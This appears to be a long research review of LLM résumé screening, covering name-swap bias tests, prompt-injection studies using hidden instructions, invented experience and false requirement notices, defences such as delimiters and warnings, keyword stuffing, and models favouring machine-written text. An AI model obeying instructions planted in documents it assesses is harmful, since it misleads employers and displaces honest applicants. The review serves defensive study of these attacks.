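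Vohra and Ravikiran ran the most careful of the recent tests. They chose their main analysis before collecting any data, then gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 résumés under 40 names. The models rated candidates, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers repeated the tests with loan applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 demographic comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600.

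This is good evidence against a large racial bias in those five models, but 12 résumés is a small sample. If most of them were clearly above or below a model's cutoff, changing the name was unlikely to change the decision. Gao and colleagues used far more varied candidates and jobs, so they had a better chance of including borderline cases.

In the ranking test, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the data are too noisy to establish that it was really larger. Roy and colleagues found an order effect in the opposite direction. Their four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. Researchers can cancel out an order effect by showing every pair in both orders, but the effect remains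 when an employer runs the comparison only once.

Roy and colleagues also tested Indian surnames linked to different castes and found no significant effect overall, but individual scores still varied widely. GPT-oss-120b gave a weakened IT résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although both names had scored 85 on the full version. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, so the examples show how unstable a single score can be but are not evidence of caste bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some models scored résumés lower when they included a name, while others scored them higher.

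Rewording the prompt seems to make little difference. Gaebler and colleagues tried several rewordings on GPT-3.5, including one that told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, and the pattern persisted. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their rating prompt and found that the effect of wording was close to zero when they compared the same résumés. One paraphrase had initially seemed to lower scores for Black names by 0.32 points on the five-point scale, but the researchers discovered that their schedule had assigned those names to weaker résumés in this part of the study. The form of the answer (a score, a forced choice or a ranking) seems to matter more than the exact wording of the prompt, although the emails in An and colleagues' study are a counterexample.

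Models may also recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four copies of a résumé with different names, it always ranked them equal, as it did when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias. A tie is also the right answer for otherwise identical résumés, so the researchers could not tell whether recognising the test affected the rankings.

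Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed 28 sets of results on fairness in hiring tools and found that 21 gave no estimate of variability. They also reanalysed the 2024 data on embedding models using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In searches that picked the top 50 from white and Black men, one model's ratio averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.04 to 1. It was below 0.8, a common warning level, in 55% of searches and below two-thirds in 21%.

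Chance alone often produces ratios below 0.8 in groups this small. If a tool picked 50 people at random from a large pool with equal numbers of white and Black men, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48% of the time. This benchmark is rough because the study's pool contained the same résumés under many names. Chance cannot explain why white men did better in every original test, but it could explain many of the low ratios in single searches.

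Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, ran into a similar problem in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They used 100 machine-written candidates and nine demographic variations to test a system that ranks candidates by the similarity of embeddings. One of their borderline warnings concerned the neutral résumés, to which they had added no demographic signal.

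### From the model to a working screening system

A screening product may never show the model the text the researchers varied. Gao and colleagues supplied candidates as structured data, so no parser could drop or change anything. Eightfold, a hiring-software company, removes names and contact details before scoring. A name-swap test of such a product should show no effect, however the underlying model treats names. Other clues to a candidate's background would remain, since the models Chen and Xiao tested could identify it from the closing section about three-quarters of the time.

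*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares Eightfold's product with general-purpose models on about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. The lowest racial impact ratio was 0.96 for Eightfold's product and between 0.64 and 0.81 for the other models. Eightfold's staff ran the study and had an obvious interest in this result. The study also did not use paired résumés, so the ratios combine any bias in the models with real differences between the groups' résumés.

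Employers also write their own instructions, or buy them with the software. The prompt Anzenberg and colleagues used listed six criteria for judging a résumé and told the model to ignore protected characteristics. Gao and colleagues gave no criteria. The gaps they found come from 14 models answering one plausible prompt, and an employer's prompt might produce larger gaps, smaller ones or none.

Most of these tests also leave out competition. GPT-3.5-turbo could approve 91% of candidates because the test set no limit on the number of interviews. An employer with ten places has to rank people, and whether a small change in Carver's score moves her across the cutoff depends on how close the other applicants' scores are to it. Wilson and Caliskan did rank candidates against one another, but their pool repeated the same résumés under different names, which probably made the scores closer together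 than those of a real set of applicants.

A recruiter may correct a model's poor ranking or accept it. Roy and colleagues did not study recruiters' behaviour, but they cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of people reviewing résumés. A gap in the model's output could therefore survive human review, but a test of the model alone cannot measure how much of that gap would remain in callbacks.

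## Laboratory tests of hidden instructions and hidden text

Some of the hireEZ résumés contain hidden text, but according to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, the researchers who searched them deliberately did not test whether the text changed hiring outcomes. The best evidence on that question comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers add text to a résumé and compare how a language model judges the résumé with and without it. The researchers give the added text directly to the model, so the results apply only where an employer's software would extract the text and pass it on.

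### Four kinds of inserted text

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) reports the broadest of these tests. Mu, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, used embeddings to find the five most similar jobs for each profile, and dropped the poor matches. Nine models then rated candidates from this pool as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Three of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12 set-ups.

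Mu and colleagues report a sample of 150 job–candidate pairs, but their figures fit 463 pairs from 150 jobs better. They compare three models on 463 pairs, and several of their percentages could not come from 150 pairs unless some answers are missing.

They tested four kinds of inserted text:

- a direct instruction to rate the candidate highly
- invented work experience that fits the job
- keywords from the job advertisement
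- a false notice that the employer has relaxed the job's requirements

They put each kind in four positions: the start of the profile's summary, the end of the summary, a field such as the candidate's name or location, and the end of the résumé. The attack success rate is the share of altered applications that get a higher rating than their unaltered versions. The table gives the rates without any defence, averaged over the four positions.

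| Model | Direct instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 23.3% | 32.8% | 14.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.9% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 16.2% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 11.9% | 28.7% | 7.3% | 66.2% |
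| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal effort | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

False requirements worked best in nine of the 12 set-ups, and keywords worked worst in ten. The contrast was greatest on GPT-4o mini, where false requirements raised 97.5% of ratings and keywords raised 6.6%.

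The false notices were much longer than the direct instruction and also specified what rating the model should give, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their false claims. The notices may have worked partly through repetition, or because they also contained a direct instruction.

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) describes hidden instructions as far more dangerous than the older trick of hiding keywords. Direct instructions beat keywords in ten set-ups, but invented experience also beat direct instructions in ten. The second result matters for real hiring because Zhang and colleagues found no instructions in over 90% of the hidden text in their résumés. A model that accepts invented experience is performing its assigned task with false information, so training it to ignore instructions in a résumé would not solve the problem.

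Where the text was placed mattered less than what it said. In Mu and colleagues' results, text in fields such as the name or location worked best in six set-ups and text at the end of the résumé in only four, although they conclude that the end works best.

### Ceilings, chance and reasoning effort

A candidate whom the model already rates a strong match cannot be rated higher, so the highest possible success rate differs between models. Without any added text, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rated 34% of candidates strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only 1% strong matches. False requirements raised about half of all ratings on both models. Among candidates not already rated strong matches, they raised about 80% of ratings on the DeepSeek model and 51% on Gemini.

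The ceiling is most striking for Qwen3 8B with reasoning off. Its figures in the table are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests they come from only 20 pairs, but Mu and colleagues also tested what appears to be the same model on 463 pairs. In that larger run, false requirements raised 80.9% of ratings, almost the maximum possible, since only 81.0% of candidates had room to rise.

Some of the successes may be due to chance, as in the name-swap tests. Mu and colleagues used the models' default temperature settings, which usually allow some randomness. They do not report rating the unaltered résumés a second time, and their success rate does not subtract the résumés that did worse.

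The keyword results roughly limit how large this error could be. Text with no effect would still succeed at the chance rate, so chance probably accounts for no more than about 7 points on GPT-4o mini. That is too little to explain a success rate of 97.5%, or the 40% for invented experience. But in the six set-ups where keywords succeeded less than 10% of the time, they may have had no effect.

The average success rate on GPT-5 mini fell from about 95% with minimal reasoning effort to about 21% with high effort. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's newer safety training may have left the GPT-5 models open to manipulation, because that training is based on whether an answer is harmful, and a favourable rating of a résumé is harmless in itself.

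The 95% figure is odd, however, because it hardly depends on what the inserted text contains. Keywords did about as well as anything else, although they never succeeded more than 23% of the time outside the GPT-5 family. Perhaps almost any added text raised the ratings, much as harmless lines won forced choices in the Sydney résumé test. A version with neutral added text would have tested this. Or the model may have given the unaltered résumés unusually low ratings in its one run on them, which a second run could have checked.

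More reasoning helped less on other models. The average success rate on GPT-OSS-120B was 30% at low effort and 29% at high effort. On Qwen3 8B, it was 42% with reasoning off (in the larger run) and 35% with reasoning on. The GPT-5 mini runs may also have differed in prompting as well as reasoning effort. Mu and colleagues say the high-effort runs used more advanced prompting, but also that all models shared one prompt.

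### Applicants whom every human rater rejected

A higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since a borderline candidate may deserve one. Mu and colleagues therefore asked three people experienced in hiring for software and machine-learning jobs to rate 61 pairs on the same three-level scale. The raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

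All three raters rejected the candidate in 19 of the pairs. Without added text, the models rated 5.3% of these candidates as potential or strong matches. With added text, the share averaged 42.2% across models, kinds of text and positions.

This is the most worrying number in the study, but it comes from only 19 pairs. Testing them on several models with 16 combinations of text and position does not make up for having so few candidates, and the margin of error could be as large as 20 percentage points either way. Mu and colleagues also report the full 42.2% as the attack success rate, although 5.3% of the candidates had passed without help, so the increase is about 37 points.

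### Competition among ten applicants

Mu and colleagues had the models rate each candidate separately. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, with no ties allowed. They shuffled the résumés in every round to cancel out order effects.

The researchers added a single sentence to a résumé that listed no new qualifications. The descriptive version of the sentence praised the candidate without giving any evidence, and the instructive version told the model to place the candidate above all the others.

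Their main measure is rank gain, the résumé's rank without the sentence minus its rank with it. If Carver came seventh without the sentence and third with it, her rank gain would be 4. They also report a success rate, the share of rounds in which the résumé moved up at all.

In the first experiment, all ten candidates had five years of experience and only one résumé contained the added sentence.

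| Model | Added sentence | Average rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.158 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.086 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.638 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.364 | 59.7% |

A gain of 4.158 places is close to the maximum in a field of ten. If the candidates are equally good, their average rank without the sentence is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10, or 5.5, so a sentence that always put its candidate first would produce an average gain of 4.5. With a gain of 4.158, the average rank after the change is about 1.3. The success rate cannot exceed 90%, because a tenth of the résumés already rank first and cannot move up. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to that limit with both sentences.

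Rank gain is also better than the success rate for telling a real effect from chance. If a model shuffled ten equal résumés at random, each résumé would move up in 45% of rounds, but its average gain would be zero. The 59.7% success rate for the instructive sentence on GPT-4o-mini is therefore hard to interpret without the average gain of 2.364 places, which random shuffling would not produce.

The descriptive results for GPT-4o-mini are hard to reconcile. An average rise of 0.638 places with a success rate of only 7.4% would require almost every success to be a jump from last place to first. One figure may be wrong, although both suggest that empty praise seldom worked on this model.

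Baxi and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence. On DeepSeek-V3.2, praise and commands worked equally well when the candidates were equal, so a neutral sentence might have worked too.

### When many applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the ten résumés, trying every combination. With five altered résumés, for instance, there are 252 combinations, and they ran 30 rounds of each. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the average gain and the success rate both fell steadily as the number of altered résumés rose, and the success rate approached zero when eight or more contained the sentence. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with instructive text.

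Much of this collapse is arithmetic. If the sentence always works, *k* altered résumés take the top *k* places, and their average rank is (*k* + 1)/2. Their average gain is then 5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2, which is 4.5 places for one altered résumé, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and 0 for ten. The gain shrinks even though the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening becomes more resilient as manipulation spreads. Each manipulator does gain less, but in the same example, when *k* of the ten applicants add the sentence, every honest applicant loses an average of *k*/2 places. If eight add it, the other two fall from an average rank of 5.5 to 9.5. The researchers did not measure these losses, and an audit that measured only the manipulators' gains would miss them.

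An applicant who hides an instruction today probably competes with few others doing the same. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the hireEZ résumés contained a hidden instruction, so in most applicant pools the benefit would be close to its maximum if the text reached a susceptible model.

### When weaker applicants overtake stronger ones

If the candidates are equally good, the employer loses little when one moves ahead of the others. Baxi and colleagues therefore also built a mixed pool of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. The job required at least five years, so even the weaker candidates were qualified.

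They report that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one. This understates the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the instructive sentence. The average unaltered rank of the five weaker candidates cannot be worse than 8, the average of places six to ten. Adding the sentence to one of their applications raised that candidate by an average of 6.496 places, so their average rank with it was about 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates.

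The other effects were smaller. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the descriptive sentence moved weaker candidates up 3.0 places on average, to about fifth or better. On GPT-4o-mini, the instructive sentence moved them up 2.6 places, and the descriptive sentence made no difference.

Stronger candidates gained only 2.0 places from the instructive sentence on DeepSeek-V3.2. They started at about third place on average, so they could not rise much further, and the small gain does not mean that the model was less manipulable by better candidates.

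These results come from one job and one measure of quality. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and a larger gap, such as a missing licence, might be harder to overcome than a five-year gap in experience.

### What defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a one-sentence rule in the prompt to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. The second was further training. They inserted an unrelated instruction into the material in each of 10,000 general-purpose examples and trained the model to identify it. They hoped the model would then be able to do the same with résumés, even though it had not trained on any résumé examples.

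They also checked how each defence affected honest applicants by counting how many unaltered résumés the model still rated a potential or strong match. The figures appear to come from one model, Qwen3 8B with reasoning off, and 463 pairs. The success rates in the table are averages over all kinds of text and positions.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
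| Rule in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Further training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The combined defence stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but it also cut the number of honest applicants accepted by about two in five, from 214 to 124.

Whether the combined defence is worthwhile depends on how many applicants cheat. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants add text like the experiment's, in line with the share of hireEZ résumés that had hidden text. The defence would stop about 26 successful manipulations and reject about 1,900 honest applicants who would have passed without it, or more than 70 for every manipulation stopped.

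Some of these rejections may be correct, because the undefended model may have accepted too many candidates. When the human raters agreed on a candidate, they usually rejected the person. But a defence that mainly makes the model stricter is a poor way to catch cheating, and an employer could make it just as strict by raising the cutoff.

The rule in the prompt also failed against the most effective attack, false requirements, reducing its success rate on this model only from 80.9% to 80.7%. The rule's effect varied widely on other models. It cut the average success rate on GPT-4o mini from 39% to 12%. On GPT-5 with minimal effort, it cut the success rate of direct instructions from 83% to 8%, but invented experience still succeeded 86% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Mu and colleagues do not report how many honest applicants these other models rejected under the rule.

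A rule that punishes cheating can also punish applicants who, as Duke University notes, may not have known that their template contained hidden text. Removing or ignoring the text would protect the employer without rejecting these applicants.

### Separating instructions from data

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source tool that cleans a résumé before the model reads it. The tool first removes text that would not appear on the page. It then restores disguised characters to their ordinary form and blanks out phrases that look like instructions to the screener.

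In the last step, the tool puts the remaining text between two markers. The employer's part of the prompt instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as material to assess and never to follow instructions found there. The tool deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant cannot end the block early.

Barach tested the tool on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an instruction. An attack counted as successful if the screener followed the instruction, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100 or promoted the candidate to the top category. All 72 attacks succeeded without any defence, 16.7% succeeded with the three filters but no markers, and none succeeded with the markers alone.

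The markers' perfect result is weak evidence about real models, because Barach tested them on a simulated screener. This short program obeys any instruction it recognises outside the markers and none inside them, so the markers could not fail. Barach acknowledges that they would work only partly on a real model, but argues that they should still work better than filters. That ranking is also built into the simulation. If a real model ignored the markers half the time, they would let through three times as many attacks as the filters did.

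The results for the tool's detector are more useful because they do not depend on how the simulated screener behaves. The detector flagged 68 of the 72 altered documents and none of the 32 clean ones. With so few clean documents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

All four documents that the detector missed contained a reworded instruction in plain view. Barach describes a "concealment dilemma" for applicants. They can reword an instruction to avoid a filter for known phrases, but hiding it creates another warning sign regardless of the wording, and leaving it visible risks a recruiter reading it.

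The dilemma is weaker for invented experience, which looks normal on the page. The tool would remove an invented claim if the applicant hid it, but separation cannot help with a visible one, because the model is supposed to consider claims about experience. The first version also cannot read PDFs, so it could not process Carver's résumé.

### Marking the résumé as data on newer models

Roy and colleagues tested separation on four real models in November 2026: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The first three are newer than any model in the studies above. None of these laboratory tests included the leading commercial models of late 2026.

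The models had to shortlist only candidates who met every mandatory requirement. The researchers inserted text into résumés that demanded a favourable decision, claimed that the employer had approved an exception, or lowered the standard of evidence. They tested the résumés without protection and with four kinds of protection. One was a warning that the résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions. The other three combined this warning with markers around the résumé, a symbol in place of every space, or an encoding that the model had to decode.

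Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed the inserted text. With both the warning and the symbols, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed it far less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to obey it. On GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack.

Roy and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall from about 96% to below 6%. The 96% cannot be an average across the four models, since one of them did not often obey even without protection. It probably describes one model or setting, so an employer should not expect the same improvement from every model.

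GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both this study and the one by Mu and colleagues, with very different results. False requirements still succeeded more than half the time when the model was told to reject cheats, but no attack succeeded when it was warned that a résumé contains only evidence. The tasks and the inserted text also differed, so the wording of the defence may not fully explain the difference. But adding a warning takes almost no effort, and an employer can easily compare several versions on its own system.

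An employer would also have to check how the protection affects honest applicants. Roy and colleagues did not measure this, and they note that such protections might change how a model interprets genuine qualifications. A model that has to decode a résumé or read it with a symbol between every two words could well make more mistakes.

The models' explanations may offer another way to catch manipulation. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which instructions in a résumé or from an unauthorised employee called for the opposite of the model's original decision. The model reversed its decision in 93 cases, and its account of the candidate contained a new error or contradiction every time. When the decision stayed the same, this happened in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A recruiter who compared the stated reasons with the visible résumé would therefore have a good chance of spotting a successful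 attack, but only if they checked recommended applicants as carefully as rejected ones.

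## Laboratory tests of keyword stuffing and AI-written applications

Applicants can also try to influence a model with text that a recruiter can read. Visible keywords and AI-written prose pass any check for hidden text, and they reach the model even if the employer's software processes the résumé as an image. Some models respond strongly to both, although the effect of AI-written prose shrinks when the input includes the rest of the application.

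### A résumé full of misplaced finance terms

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the independent researcher Kevin Webster tested keyword stuffing on 13 versions of eight free chatbots. Webster wrote résumés for two applicants with no finance experience who were seeking a job as director of finance in PepsiCo's snacks division. One résumé described a successful career in the service industry in polished prose. The other also described service work but used finance terms throughout in ways that made no sense, such as mentioning overheard conversations about working capital.

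Each chatbot acted as an experienced recruiter and rated both résumés from 1 to 100. Webster ran every test three times, each in a new chat, for a total of 78 ratings. Grok 3 gave the plain résumé an average of 15 and the stuffed one 92. Magistral, the reasoning model in Mistral's Le Chat, gave them 10 and 89.5. Three whole numbers can't average 89.5, so one rating may be missing. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated both résumés low, and the keywords made no difference. GPT-4o described the stuffed résumé as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience.

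Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 77 points, even with only three runs. Grok 3's ratings hardly varied when Webster submitted the same nameless résumé repeatedly in another part of the audit. A bigger limitation is that the test used only one pair of résumés, which differed in more than their keywords.

Webster concludes that Grok 3 could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. For an HR job, it gave 92 to both an HR manager and a call-centre manager, and 89 to a finance manager. But it gave 15 to the plain service résumé, so it could identify some unsuitable candidates. It may have given about 90 to almost any résumé with enough business vocabulary.

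Hidden keywords had much weaker effects in the tests by Mu and colleagues, whose candidates already roughly matched the job and probably shared some of its vocabulary. Webster's applicants had far more room to improve. A recruiter who opened the stuffed résumé would reject it at once, so the trick would help only if it got the applicant past a stage that no person checks. A real applicant would also use the terms more plausibly, which might fool GPT-4o as well.

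### Models choosing between their own writing and a person's

AI rewriting is harder for a recruiter to spot than keyword stuffing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common, removed the opening summary from each and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then picked the stronger of the two summaries without being given the work history, education or skills.

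Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other one. After they adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features, this gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points for the five larger models with the strongest preference. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for a Llama model with three billion parameters, and an even smaller Llama model showed no self-preference.

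The models' summaries may have been better in ways that the adjustment missed. To check, the researchers paid 18 people to compare pairs of summaries. The three models in this check still chose their own summaries when people had preferred the human-written ones. In another check, the models only polished the wording of the original summary, as many applicants would ask them to. The preference was weaker but remained.

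Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Ten résumés competed for four interviews, and the screening model had written the summaries of five of them. Those five were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, résumés with the model's summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places and those with human-written summaries about 1.5. But Xu and colleagues use "more likely" elsewhere for a gap in percentage points, and if they do so here, résumés with the model's summaries filled more than three places.

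Every pool contained two versions of each candidate, which a real pool would not. The simulation also had no applicants who had used a model other than the employer's, so it can't show whether using the same model matters.

### A taste for their own prose or for any model's

Xu and colleagues found mixed results when they had models compare their own summaries with another model's. After adjustment for writing features, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points and to Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used people's judgments to control for quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant self-preference, but the human sample was too small to rule one out. For example, Llama's estimated preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's was 13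 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

Evidence from outside hiring suggests that most of the effect is a general preference for machine-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model judged text by all five, so Żatuchin could separate a model's extra preference for its own text from the preference all the models shared for that text. The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points and was not significant. The experiment would probably have detected an extra preference of 3.4 points or more. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time.

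Some reported self-preference also comes from uncertainty in the judging model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies on tasks such as mathematics and summarising news. When a judge had favoured its own wrong or inferior answer, they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge favoured the replacement just as often, the original choice was not evidence of self-preference. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant after this comparison.

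An applicant facing an LLM screener therefore probably gains more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses. DeepSeek-V3 may be an exception, since it favored its own summaries in most of these tests.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and Llama's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the original gaps to 30 and 23. But random votes from the small models would have halved the original gaps, to about 41 and 40, so much of the improvement may come from making the choice more random, which would also make the screener worse at finding the better résumé.

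### Cover letters with and without the CV

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of writer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. For each of ten real job advertisements, they chose 50 real CVs, half of which were a strong fit and half a moderate one. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine of these models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone or both. The researchers ran each test four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

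The researchers compared each letter's score with the average score the same evaluator gave all eleven letters for that candidate. When evaluators saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, 0.53 below. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's letters fell from 0.44 points above average to 0.05 below.

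The difference between strong and moderate candidates was much larger, at 2.25 points on the CV alone. This is a good reason to be cautious about the results of Xu and colleagues, whose evaluators saw only a short summary. The evaluators' preference for machine-written text might also have shrunk if they had seen the whole résumé, but Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters, so they could not test this.

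Self-preference was small when evaluators saw both documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above average, but evaluators as a group also rated them 0.10 points above average, so only about half of the advantage was specific to DeepSeek's own ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated its own letters 0.14 points above average, barely more than the group's 0.12. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters.

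Pagan and colleagues traced most of these preferences to measurable features of the writing. When evaluators saw only the letter, they favoured similarity to the job advertisement far more than anything else, including readability. GPT-4o-mini's letters followed the advertisement most closely, which helps explain why they did well in that test. The models thus favour a polished form of what keyword stuffers attempt, though a letter that closely addresses the job can also indicate a well-matched applicant.

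Small differences in score can still change who makes a shortlist. The researchers had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates by CV and marked the top 25 as stronger. They then gave the stronger candidates letters by one model and the weaker candidates letters by another. Even when everyone used the same writer, roughly two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top half. In the worst pairing, with letters by Llama 3.1 8B for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, about 1.8 more fell out, about doubling the number displaced.

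This is the most extreme of 110 possible pairings, and real applicants would not divide so cleanly. Pagan and colleagues argue that the disadvantage falls on poorer applicants, who have to run small models such as Llama 3.1 8B on their own computers. That seems doubtful, because most people without a subscription would use a free chatbot, and Webster tested eight of those. The more relevant comparison is probably between applicants who use a good chatbot, free or paid, and those who use none.

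### Applicants who say they trust AI

An applicant's comments about AI can also affect the result. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the opening paragraph of each of 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed strong trust in AI, and another described using it without taking a view. A sceptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people. The fourth did not mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé, and the researchers showed them every pair in both orders.

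The sceptical version lost to each of the others on all seven models. Its losses to the version that didn't mention AI exceeded its wins by between 6% of comparisons, on Claude 3 Haiku, and 62%, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Expressing trust had no consistent benefit. The trusting version beat the neutral one by 37 points on GPT-4o but lost to it by 34 on Gemini 3 Flash. Simply mentioning AI helped on every model, even for occupations such as cooking that have little to do with AI.

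Models may treat a mention of AI as evidence of a useful skill, but this does not explain why they marked down applicants who knew the technology and wanted to check its output. Such checking should be an advantage in a payroll specialist like Carver. The preference for AI may extend beyond résumés, since *BiasLab* (2026) reports that all ten models it tested favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone.

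Mao and colleagues gave the models almost no chance to call two versions equal. As in the Sydney résumé test, a forced choice between nearly identical applications can make a slight preference look large. When Mao and colleagues tested different candidates against each other, attitude toward AI had a small effect compared with real differences in qualifications. An applicant who praises AI insincerely would probably gain little unless the competition was very close.

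### An employer that rewrites every résumé

If AI editing raises scores, an employer could give every applicant that benefit. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer run each résumé through its own language model, score both the submitted version and the rewritten one, and use the higher score. Each applicant then has two chances to pass the cutoff, and the employer doesn't need to know who used AI.

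Suppose Carver's original résumé scores below the cutoff. Let *a* be the chance that a rewrite by her own tool would pass, and *h* the chance that the employer's rewrite would. Under ordinary screening she passes with probability *a*. With two versions, she fails only if both rewrites fail, so she passes with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

If her chance under ordinary screening is *a*₁ and that of an equally qualified applicant with a better tool is *a*₂, the gap between them shrinks from *a*₂ − *a*₁ to (*a*₂ − *a*₁)(1 − *h*). For example, if *a*₁ is 0.2, *a*₂ is 0.6 and *h* is 0.5, their chances rise from 20% and 60% to 60% and 80%, and the gap falls from 40 percentage points to 20.

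This result depends on several assumptions. Cohen and colleagues divide a résumé into fundamental features, such as skills and years of experience, and style features, such as grammar and vocabulary. They assume that a rewrite completely replaces the style and leaves the fundamentals unchanged. For this to hold, the employer's model must not invent experience, and its rewrite must not depend on how much the applicant's tool had already improved the résumé. They also assume that applicants with good and poor tools are equally qualified on average, that editing takes no money or effort, and that applicants know which version of their résumé will score higher. The last assumption is unrealistic for applicants who can't see the employer's software.

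Cohen and colleagues also assume that the employer sets the cutoff high enough to reject every unqualified applicant, then accepts as many qualified ones as it can. Under this assumption, a second chance can help only qualified people. In practice, some unqualified applicants would pass on the second attempt. The researchers further assume that the employer's LLM is no stronger than the best one applicants use, so that the same cutoff still rejects everyone who is unqualified. A stronger LLM might lift unqualified applicants over the cutoff, and the employer would have to raise it.

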